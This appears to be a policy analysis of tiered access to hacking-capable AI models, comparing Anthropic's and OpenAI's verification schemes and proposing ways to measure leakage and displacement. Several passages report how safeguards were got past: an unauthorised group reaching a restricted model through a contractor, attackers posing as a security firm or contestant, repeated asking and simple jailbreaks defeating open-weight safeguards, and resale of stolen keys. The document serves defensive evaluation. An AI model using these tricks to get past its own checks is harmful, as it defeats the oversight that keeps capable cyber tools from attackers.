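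These figures count flaws that people have found, not flaws they have repaired. Outsiders can't check how many the partners have fixed in their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software quietly, so only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects are visible. Anthropic lists these in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck:

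| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Not yet in the public ledger | 30,617 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Waiting for Anthropic to report it | 193 |
| Reported, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Total | 37,966 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings "a staggering failure", but most of those findings are candidates that nobody has checked. By early October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It makes more sense to compare the 217 fixes with the 5,083 findings that had reached maintainers, which gives a fix rate of about 4 percent.

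That is still low, though the ledger probably misses some fixes. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger lists as fixed, and vendors usually publish a flaw once a fix exists. Anthropic also updates the ledger in occasional batches, which could partly explain why the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

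Many of the newer reports are also less reliable. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, and in October it launched a scanner that leaves maintainers to assess the findings themselves. By early November, the curl project had assessed 25 of its reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six, all of low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of its findings are real. Either the unverified reports are much less accurate than those it has reviewed, or curl is unusual because other AI tools had already searched it heavily.

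Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because exploitation would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws first.

Anthropic accepts that repairs are behind. When it announced a programme for critical infrastructure, it said that Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Glasswing has clearly increased defensive work, but how much it has strengthened defences depends mostly on what partners have repaired in their own software.

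### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The merged scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, has three tiers, all of which include Anthropic's strongest cyber models. Existing Glasswing members move into the highest tier. The rules below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

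| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
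| Main evidence | Identity or business registration, description of the work | Proof of a testing record, plus background checks | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier still blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest tier. Anthropic bans some uses in all tiers, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

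The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A company's internal team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that the testers have relevant certificates or past work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, to a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

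The security rules also get stricter with each tier. Defense users need a password and a second login step, and any key that lets their software use the model must expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need a login method that a fake website can't capture and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. Red Team organisations must also control their testers' devices and network connections.

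Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention, which makes those users harder to trace. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier get it while the review continues.

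The step from Defense to Red Team Access is much larger than the names suggest. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Opus 5.5 handled 50 tasks in a test called CyScenarioBench:

- Without verification, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, they blocked 46.
- With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards at all.

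On these tasks, the check on Red Team applicants therefore replaces the safeguards entirely. Wrongly admitting someone to the Defense tier would matter much less, so a two-day decision is easier to justify.

Approval at any tier covers only an organisation's own security work, including independent bug hunting. To serve clients, a member needs a second approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts services in which the member's staff operate the model and give clients only finished work. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but not yet products that let customers write their own prompts. Direct access carries the greatest risk, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), because a malicious user can try to steer the model.

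This is the AI equivalent of a clinic that makes patients take their dose on site. The comparison isn't exact, because a description of a flaw can help an attacker who doesn't have the model that found it. Anthropic limits that risk in its scanning product by letting customers scan only code they own.

### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI began in February 2026 with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a limited set of organisations received more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

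In April, OpenAI expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model with fewer restrictions, for a smaller group of vetted users (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published software flaw to compare the three levels of access that existed by May. The standard model refused to write a demonstration exploit. Verified users could get one, but only the Cyber model would also test it against a live target.

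OpenAI reorganised these levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Individual adults can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI released its newest specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November, and users need Red access and a separate approval to use it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits researchers set. This could reduce accidents but wouldn't stop a user who deliberately set the wrong target.

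| | Anthropic, December 2026 | OpenAI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense | Blue |
| Tiers for organisations only | Red Team, Specialized | Red, with extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| What the lowest tier adds | The strongest models, with most offensive work still blocked | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Offering it to customers | Needs a second approval | Not allowed, though partners have a separate programme |

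In the lowest tier, Anthropic gives users its strongest models but limits the tasks they can use them for, while OpenAI limits both the tasks and the models. GPT-6.2 Astra treats a Blue user like any other member of the public. An incident responder might prefer Anthropic's approach because a stronger model helps even with purely defensive work. Under OpenAI's approach, a Blue user who is dishonest or jailbreaks the remaining safeguards can do less damage.

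OpenAI also leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and in its coding app the user must switch them on for each request. This precaution takes little effort. Someone who steals an ordinary session still faces the usual safeguards, and each use of the extra capability leaves a record that the user chose it.

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about what its verified users have found. It said in April that Codex Security, its scanning product, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical or high-severity flaws. That figure measures the product rather than the access scheme. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* pledged $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for essential services.

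### A chosen group or broad verification?

Anthropic expected other developers, and eventually attackers, to have models as capable as Mythos before long. It argued for giving Mythos first to a small group of organisations whose software nearly everyone uses, so that they could repair serious flaws before then. The argument depends on repairs keeping up with findings, and a head start of several months helps much less if most findings are still unchecked when it ends.

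OpenAI argued in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, that software could apply to many people. This approach helps small defenders most, since a hospital's two-person security team would never be on a list of launch partners. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which suggests that selecting users individually also favours those with good connections. But identity checks show little about what people intend to do with their access, since a criminal can have a valid passport.

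The two companies were also restricting different kinds of models. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, while OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive about security work than GPT-5.5, but not significantly more capable. OpenAI used broad verification for its ordinary models but still chose the users of its permissive ones by hand. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore about how dangerous each model was.

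Since October the schemes have been similar, with quick checks for a restricted lower tier and slow checks for a permissive upper tier. This seems better than either approach alone. Wrongly admitting someone to the lower tier does little harm, so the developer can accept many applicants there, and reviewers can spend their time on the few who want the most dangerous tools.

Even a small number of organisations can have many users. If 200 Glasswing members each filled the 25 places allowed in the Specialized tier, 5,000 people would have the most permissive access Anthropic offers. A developer estimating leakage should count people and accounts, not member organisations. Attackers could gain access to those accounts mainly through breaches, impostors and resale.

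### A two-person testing firm applies

Suppose two penetration testers who set up a company ten months ago to test websites for local clinics want Anthropic's Red Team Access. One has a recognised certificate in offensive security, and the other has 12 years of experience but no certificate. A software vendor recently credited one of them personally, rather than the company, for reporting a flaw.

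They should get Defense Access without much trouble if they can prove who they are, describe their work and meet the security rules. It would help them check whether a reported flaw is real, but it probably wouldn't help much with their main business, because the Defense tier blocked nearly all the tasks in Anthropic's test.

For Red Team Access they have none of the standard proofs in the firm's name. Anthropic has another route for smaller firms, which requires all of the following:

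- A business registration at least one year old
- Public information about the firm's testing services
- At least two testers with offensive security certificates
- A redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm fails the first and third requirements. It can reapply after seven days, but it won't be old enough for another two months, and the experienced tester may need even longer to earn a certificate. Both members of a two-person firm must qualify, whereas an established firm with 50 testers could still pass with one weak tester.

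Even if their application were approved, they couldn't start work for the clinics. Testing a client's website counts as external use, so they would have to apply again to run a managed service, and the target for that decision is about a week. They would also have to operate the model themselves and review everything before a client saw it. Most small firms could accept those conditions, but the delay might lose them a contract.

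Suppose another two-person firm meets every requirement, but its owners intend to attack systems without permission. Its registration, certificates and past reports could all be genuine. They show that the firm exists, has skills and has done lawful work, but not what it will do next. Goldberg and Martin, the ransomware offenders described earlier, had real careers in security.

More paperwork would therefore exclude more honest small firms without necessarily stopping a dishonest one. Some of the protection has to come from monitoring and penalties after admission. The developer knows the owners' names and can usually inspect their activity, so owners who misuse the capability risk losing both their access and a legitimate business, which should deter those with something to lose.

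Provisional access might reduce both kinds of error. A new firm could get Red Team Access for one named client's systems for a month, after the developer confirmed the client's permission through a contact it found independently. This would let an honest firm build a record without waiting until it is a year old. A dishonest firm would have to name a target, and its requests about any other system would stand out in the logs. Each applicant would take more staff time, which is a serious drawback when reviews are already running late.

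### Biology

The same steps apply to biology, but the balance between benefit and risk is different. Almost every organisation has software to defend, while few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Most of them work in universities, companies and government laboratories that already have safety committees. A developer can therefore limit access to a small group without excluding nearly as many legitimate users as it would in cybersecurity.

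Existing controls on physical materials can also help with verification. American laboratories that work with certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and the FBI checks the staff who handle them. A developer could require proof of registration for the most sensitive work. But many scientists who study vaccines or disease outbreaks never handle these pathogens, so registration would be a poor requirement for a lower tier.

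OpenAI described such a scheme in its system card for GPT-5, a safety report published in August 2025. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence could use a version with fewer restrictions on dual-use biology, while safeguards against help with weapons stayed on. OpenAI said it would rely partly on those customers' own safety oversight. Anthropic keeps cyber and biology access separate. Its cyber programme leaves the biology safeguards on in every tier, so a bank's trusted penetration tester gets no extra help with pathogens. Other developers should also keep the two separate, because evidence that someone is a competent hacker doesn't show whether they need a virus protocol.

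The argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. A maintainer can sometimes fix a software flaw within a day, but a vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. Wider access could speed up that work, but it would be reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of benefit before opening a biology tier than before opening a cyber one.

Tiered access is also hard to apply to biological design tools, which are specialised models that propose new proteins or DNA sequences. Academic groups build many of these tools and publish the weights so that other scientists can check and extend their work, but the groups then cannot verify users, keep logs or withdraw access.

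Some developers instead remove dangerous data from the training set. The Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for its DNA model Evo 2, then published the model. This makes the public version worse at designing such viruses, and nobody has to vet users. However, someone with the right data and skills may be able to train the ability back in.

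Managed access could complement this approach. The developer would publish the restricted version and keep a more capable one on a server, where approved scientists could submit design tasks and receive the results without downloading the model. An academic group may lack the staff to review applicants and monitor requests, so a university or public funder would probably have to run the server for several tools at once. Most users would never need the more capable version, since designing an enzyme or antibody seldom requires knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous.

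## Checking tiered access for leakage and displacement

A tiered-access scheme can fail because the restricted model reaches people the developer never approved (leakage), or because people who are refused access do the same harm with another model (displacement). Stricter admission rules should reduce leakage but may increase displacement, so an evaluator has to check for each separately.

| What to check | Observable sign | Who holds the data |
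|---|---|---|
| Misuse by admitted users | Work on systems whose owners never gave permission | The developer, the owners of the systems |
| Stolen or resold accounts | Sudden changes in how much an account is used, where and for what; offers of access on criminal markets | The developer, the member organisation, firms that watch those markets |
| Impostors | Credentials that the issuing body doesn't recognise; the same documents behind several applications | The developer, company registries, accreditation bodies |
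| Refused users who go elsewhere | Traces of open-weight or rival models in attacks | Incident responders, rival developers, companies that host models |

The developer sees what people ask the model but seldom learns what happens to the target. Incident responders, who see the damage, seldom know which model the attacker used. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, reports that several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. It also finds no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

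### Admitted users

A request seldom shows whether the target's owner has agreed to it, so an evaluator could draw a random sample of accounts, list the systems each one worked on, and ask the owners whether they gave permission.

If an audit of 1,000 accounts finds no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. In a tier of 5,000 people, that would be 15 people misusing a very capable hacking model. The calculation assumes that auditors would recognise misuse when they saw it. They would have little to look at for members exempt from data retention, so those accounts need to be counted separately.

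Monitoring may also become less reliable. Anthropic finds that the techniques people request distinguish its highest-risk users, but expects this to change as more attackers request the same techniques. It thinks the better sign will be scaffolding, the software people build around a model so that it can carry out several stages of an attack by itself. Lawful testers build scaffolding too, so this sign may work better on the public model than in a tier full of testers.

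No developer seems to have published a rate of misuse by tier.

### The Mythos leak

In the best-documented leak from a restricted tier, a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, but no admitted partner was involved. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks.

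Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. This wording suggests that the company learned of the leak from outside rather than from its own monitoring. If so, the group went unnoticed for about two weeks while Anthropic had only about 50 partner organisations to watch.

The reassurance about cyberattacks is weak evidence, because Bloomberg presumably relied partly on what the group told it. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing how many people had access, how many requests they made and whether they found any serious flaws.

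An evaluator who counted only Glasswing partners' accounts would have missed this case. The number of admitted accounts, E in the earlier formula, should include contractors and anyone else who can access the model while helping to run it.

Some alarming reports about Mythos describe lawful use. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that this referred to testing in which Anthropic and US agencies had cooperated, so it is evidence of what could happen if access leaked, not that it has leaked.

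### Impostors

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. The operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring, closed the accounts and notified the victims. It didn't say how many people were involved. The campaign scored 100, the maximum, on a risk scale that Anthropic later developed.

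Google's threat researchers described a similar trick that month, in which an attacker posed as a contestant in a hacking competition. Both are examples of masquerading, in which an attacker claims a connection to a sanctioned outlet to seem legitimate.

Neither case was a failure of tiered access, because the attackers used ordinary accounts and nobody had checked their story. The espionage case supports verification, since a reviewer could have called the security firm.

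An evaluator could estimate how many impostors get through by rechecking a random sample of accepted applications with the bodies that issued the documents. The share that fails would be a minimum estimate, since a genuine firm with dishonest owners would pass.

### Stolen and resold accounts

Criminals can buy stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys (codes that let a program use a model and charge the cost to a customer), according to the security company Rapid7. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes how they can also buy jailbroken models and hacking services built on AI. Thieves also try to steal keys in bulk. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects companies' software to AI models, within 36 hours of its disclosure, and targeted databases that held the companies' keys.

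Counting advertisements would be a poor measure of leakage, because someone advertising a restricted model may not have access to it. Rapid7 describes the market as volatile and full of hype, with some sellers passing off public models as something special at inflated prices.

Investigators could test such an offer by buying access and sending a distinctive but harmless question. If the question appears in the developer's logs, the seller has real access, and the developer knows which account to close. If it doesn't, the seller is probably using another model. Repeating the test every month would show whether resale was growing, though it would miss sellers who deal only with people they know.

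A stolen key to an ordinary account gives the thief a model with its public safeguards on. The theft matters more if the account belongs to a verified tester, but nobody has published how many stolen accounts belong to verified testers. A developer should be able to count these accounts, and should also record how long each thief had access, because a seven-day limit on keys, such as Anthropic's, is meant to shorten that time rather than prevent the theft.

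### Refused users

Honest users whom a model refuses to help are easier to follow than criminals, because they will often say what they did next. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face wanted a model to help it sort through records of the attack. According to the assurance firm LRQA, the company said it couldn't use public hosted models, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept its internal data on its own network.

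LRQA points out that Hugging Face has an interest in promoting such models. Even so, the case shows that displacement can affect defenders during an emergency, when they can't wait two days for verification. The displacement did Hugging Face little harm because a good enough substitute was available, but an attacker could have downloaded it too.

A user who is refused access could also jailbreak a rival's public model. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in tests of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The developers can fix those models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

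The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offers a rare chance to measure displacement, because everyone lost access on the same day and regained it about three weeks later. Hosting companies could check whether security-related use of other models rose when the suspension began and fell when it ended. The fall would be more informative than the rise, since GLM-5.2 also came out in June and would have attracted users anyway. Many of the security experts who protested against the suspension already used other models regularly, so this check may miss some of the switching.

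Anthropic takes much longer to review some applications for Red Team Access than others, for reasons that may have little to do with who the applicants are. As another test, researchers could survey applicants to see whether those who waited longer did more of their work on open-weight models. None of this would reveal much about criminals.

### Where attackers get their AI now

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as calling it "a marked rise" but gives no number. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

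The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through an attack. Developers originally designed them for lawful testing. The agency says they have become cheap to run largely because attackers can combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

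Lawful testing tools have leaked to attackers, but no tiered-access scheme controlled those tools. The agency's description is also consistent with displacement to open-weight models and with the resale of accounts. The agency doesn't say how much each contributes or which models the resellers offer.

GAO describes two incidents from 2026, based on industry reports. In February, a person with little skill used several commercial AI services and login details stolen in earlier incidents to attack devices with weak passwords. In June, investigators found that someone had set up a group of AI agents to test malicious software against security products. The February attacker needed no restricted model, and better passwords would probably have stopped much of the attack.

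Developers' threat reports cover a smaller part of the problem in more detail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's reports, says they contain evidence that AI lets unskilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. It also warns that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. If a developer detects less misuse, it could therefore be because its safeguards work or because its worst users have left.

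### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting a model prevents little misuse once anyone can download another model that does the same things. Several organisations have estimated how long downloadable models take to match restricted ones at hacking.

In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and on longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. The institute considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

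GLM-5.3 had come out by September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with closed models using an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) instead compares it with Mythos Preview, which came out five months before the report, and concludes that models with similar abilities "have now arrived".

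| Source | Open-weight models | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | About 5 months, by implication |

The last two estimates disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. A gap of six or seven months would put it level with the closed models of early 2026, just before Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's account, it has roughly caught up with Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that models without strong safeguards are dangerous. Outside tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is very capable but still behind the leading models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly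 available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The estimates also depend on the task. Lawfare cites an evaluation in which an earlier Chinese model, Kimi 2.5, was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models released only a month or two before it. But it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the abilities that tiered access mainly restricts.

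Safeguards on the open-weight models add little delay. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

### What a short gap means for a restriction

Suppose the gap is six months. If defenders need one month to get access and two months to search their software, they have three months to repair what they find before attackers can use a similar model. If the gap shrinks by a third, to four months, the time for repairs falls by two-thirds, to one month.

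Glasswing shows how tight the timing is. GLM-5.3 was available by mid-September, but in early November Anthropic's ledger still showed fixes for only about 4 percent of the open-source flaws the company had reported.

A developer can still gain from restricting each new model, because every release starts a new period of protection. The difference in ability between the newest models and open-weight ones may also be growing, even if the gap in months is not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. If open-weight models trail by six months when abilities are rising this quickly, attackers without access to the newest models lack a lot of capability. AISI warns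 that its estimate for mid-2026 doesn't predict how quickly open-weight models will match the recent jumps.

### Attacks rose after tiered access began

OpenAI opened its first cyber tier in February 2026, Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, and by November British officials were reporting many more AI-assisted attacks. We can't tell from the dates alone whether tiered access failed, because several other causes of attacks changed in the same months.

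The models available to everyone improved between the launch of Glasswing and the November warning, with the releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The rise that the British agency describes began in September, about when GLM-5.3 came out. That timing fits open-weight models better than a leak in April, though a leaked model could have taken months to spread.

AI-assisted attacks also became cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, so its cost isn't directly comparable. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, each attempt cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could attempt 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The number of attacks could therefore grow even if the number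 of attackers and their skill stayed the same.

Reporting probably changed as well. Sophos says that AI assistance is often invisible in the records of an attack. In one of its cases, investigators could prove that AI was used only because the attacker had left the software on a device they could examine. If 200 attacks a month use AI and responders recognise 10 percent of them, they report 20. If responders learn to recognise 30 percent, they report 60, even though the number of attacks stays the same. The new frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect than a careful human.

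The types of attack are more informative than the total. If leaked access to restricted models were driving the rise, more attackers should be using previously unknown flaws. But the attacks the British agency describes don't require Mythos. It says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

There is similar evidence from 3 November, when officials pointed to a surge in the flaws vendors were finding and fixing, with more than a thousand patched in the Linux kernel in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. If Mythos had leaked widely in April, some rise should have been visible by then. This is evidence against a large leak but doesn't rule out a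 small one, because a skilled attacker who uses an unknown flaw sparingly may go unnoticed for a long time.

None of this shows that tiered access worked, either. Attacks might have risen just as much if every model had been public, particularly if most attackers were content with cheap tools and familiar weaknesses.

### Comparisons that would be informative

A good start would be to compare misuse per account across tiers, provided the developer corrects for how closely it monitors each one. Suppose it finds misuse in 4 of every 10,000 public accounts and 10 of every 10,000 top-tier accounts. If monitoring catches 10 percent of misuse on public accounts and 80 percent in the top tier, the true rates are 40 and 12.5 per 10,000, so misuse is less common in the top tier even though the developer detects more of it there. The developer could estimate how much it catches by having staff imitate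 misuse on test accounts without telling the reviewers.

A lower misuse rate in the top tier would still be weak evidence about how the extra capability affects people's behavior, because the developer chose those members for being trustworthy. It would be better to compare the same members' behavior before and after they move up a tier. Anthropic may already have the records for this, since many applicants for Red Team Access could use the lower tier while they wait. The harm from each case would need a separate measure, because one misuser with the strongest model could do more damage than dozens with the public one.

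Evaluators could also count attacks that seem to need an ability found only in restricted models. This would take cooperation between the people who investigate attacks and the people who run the models:

1. Investigators pick out attacks that used a previously unknown flaw or an unusually difficult exploit.
2. A trusted laboratory gives the same problem to the best open-weight models available on the date of the attack, with many attempts and a generous budget.
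3. If those models fail and a restricted model succeeds, the attack goes on a shortlist.
4. The developer searches its logs for anyone who worked on that flaw before the attack.

A match in the logs would be strong evidence of leakage or misuse, and would identify the account. A shortlisted attack without a match would be ambiguous, because human experts found and exploited difficult flaws long before AI could. Investigators would therefore need to compare the number of shortlisted attacks with the number of equally difficult attacks in earlier years. If the number rose from 12 a year to 14, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about a third of the time. A rise to 40 would be hard to explain without AI, though the AI could be an attacker's own private model.

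The test works only while the restricted model is ahead of the alternatives. For Mythos Preview, that means roughly April to September 2026. After that, an attacker could plausibly have used GLM-5.3 for some of the same work. Evaluators would need to preserve the logs and attack records from those months, and Anthropic and the incident responders would have to agree to share them.

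## Deciding on access: a worked case for a model that can hack

Suppose a developer has built a model that can find serious software flaws and write working exploits for them, and no open-weight model can do this yet. The developer could block this capability for everyone, give verified users tiered access to it, or release it in full to everyone.

The calculation below compares the three choices by counting successful attacks, because repairs lower that number and misused accounts raise it. It covers only what people do with the model before open-weight models catch up, since attackers and defenders could both use those models afterward.

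### The assumptions

Every figure in this table is an assumption, though some have evidence behind them.

| Input | Assumed value | Assumed range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts admitted to the tiers | 5,000 | Fixed | 200 organisations with 25 users each |
| Extra flaws fixed per month, once repairs begin | 500 | 30 to 5,000 | Low end from Anthropic's public ledger |
| Months until open-weight models catch up | 6 | 4 to 7 | Recent estimates of the gap in hacking ability |
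| Attacks prevented by each fix | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | Attackers exploit about 1 percent of flaws; ten attacks per exploited flaw is a guess |
| Share of accounts misused | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.5% | Guess |
| Extra attacks per misused account | 20 | 5 to 100 | Guess |
| Attacks prevented by diverting attackers | 0 | 0 to 10 | Committed attackers have little reason to apply |

The range for fixes is wide because so little data is public. The ledger's 217 fixes in seven months come to about 30 a month. Fewer than half of the Glasswing partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Fixing 5,000 a month for four months would repair about 15 percent of the 129,000 flaws the partners found in that time.

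Todd also cites a VulnCheck count for the first half of 2026, in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered by AI. That is 1.3 percent, roughly the rate for all flaws. The rate could be higher for flaws that nobody repairs, particularly once attackers have better models.

The calculation also leaves out the growth effect, on the assumption that nearly all applicants already work in security.

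### Comparing the three choices

For tiered access, the steps are:

1. The developer needs one month to admit users, who need two months to search their software. That leaves three months for repairs, or 1,500 fixes.
2. At 0.1 attacks per fix, the repairs prevent 150 attacks.
3. If 0.1 percent of 5,000 accounts are misused, that is five accounts. At 20 attacks each, they cause 100 attacks.
4. The tiers therefore lead to 50 fewer attacks than refusing everyone.

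Suppose the developer releases the model to everyone, and 200,000 people use it for security work. Repairs start a month earlier because nobody waits for approval. They run at 1,000 a month, only twice the rate under tiers, because maintainers can't keep up with many more reports. The misuse rate stays at 0.1 percent, which is generous to this option, since nobody has screened the users.

| | Refuse everyone | Tiers | Release to all |
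|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts used for security work | 0 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Extra flaws fixed | 0 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Attacks prevented | 0 | 150 | 400 |
| Accounts misused | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| Attacks caused | 0 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Net change in attacks | 0 | −50 | +3,600 |

Someone might jailbreak a public version of the model that refuses this work. That risk is about the same whether or not the developer also opens tiers, so it doesn't affect the choice between the first two columns.

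### The break-even rate of misuse

Tiered access stops being better than refusal when misused accounts cause as many attacks as the repairs prevent:

Break-even misuse rate = attacks prevented / (accounts × attacks per misused account)

The break-even rate for the tiers is 150 / (5,000 × 20), or 0.15 percent, between seven and eight of the 5,000 accounts. For release to all, it is 0.01 percent, or 20 of 200,000 accounts. If the tiers also diverted enough attackers to prevent ten attacks, their break-even rate would rise only to 0.16 percent.

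The next table changes one input at a time. The last column keeps the misuse rate at 0.1 percent.

| Input and range | Break-even misuse rate | Refusal becomes better if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes per month, 30 to 5,000 | 0.009% to 1.5% | Below about 330 |
| Months until open-weight models catch up, 4 to 7 | 0.05% to 0.2% | Below 5 |
| Attacks prevented per fix, 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.03% to 0.75% | Below about 0.07 |
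| Attacks per misused account, 5 to 100 | 0.6% to 0.03% | Above 30 |

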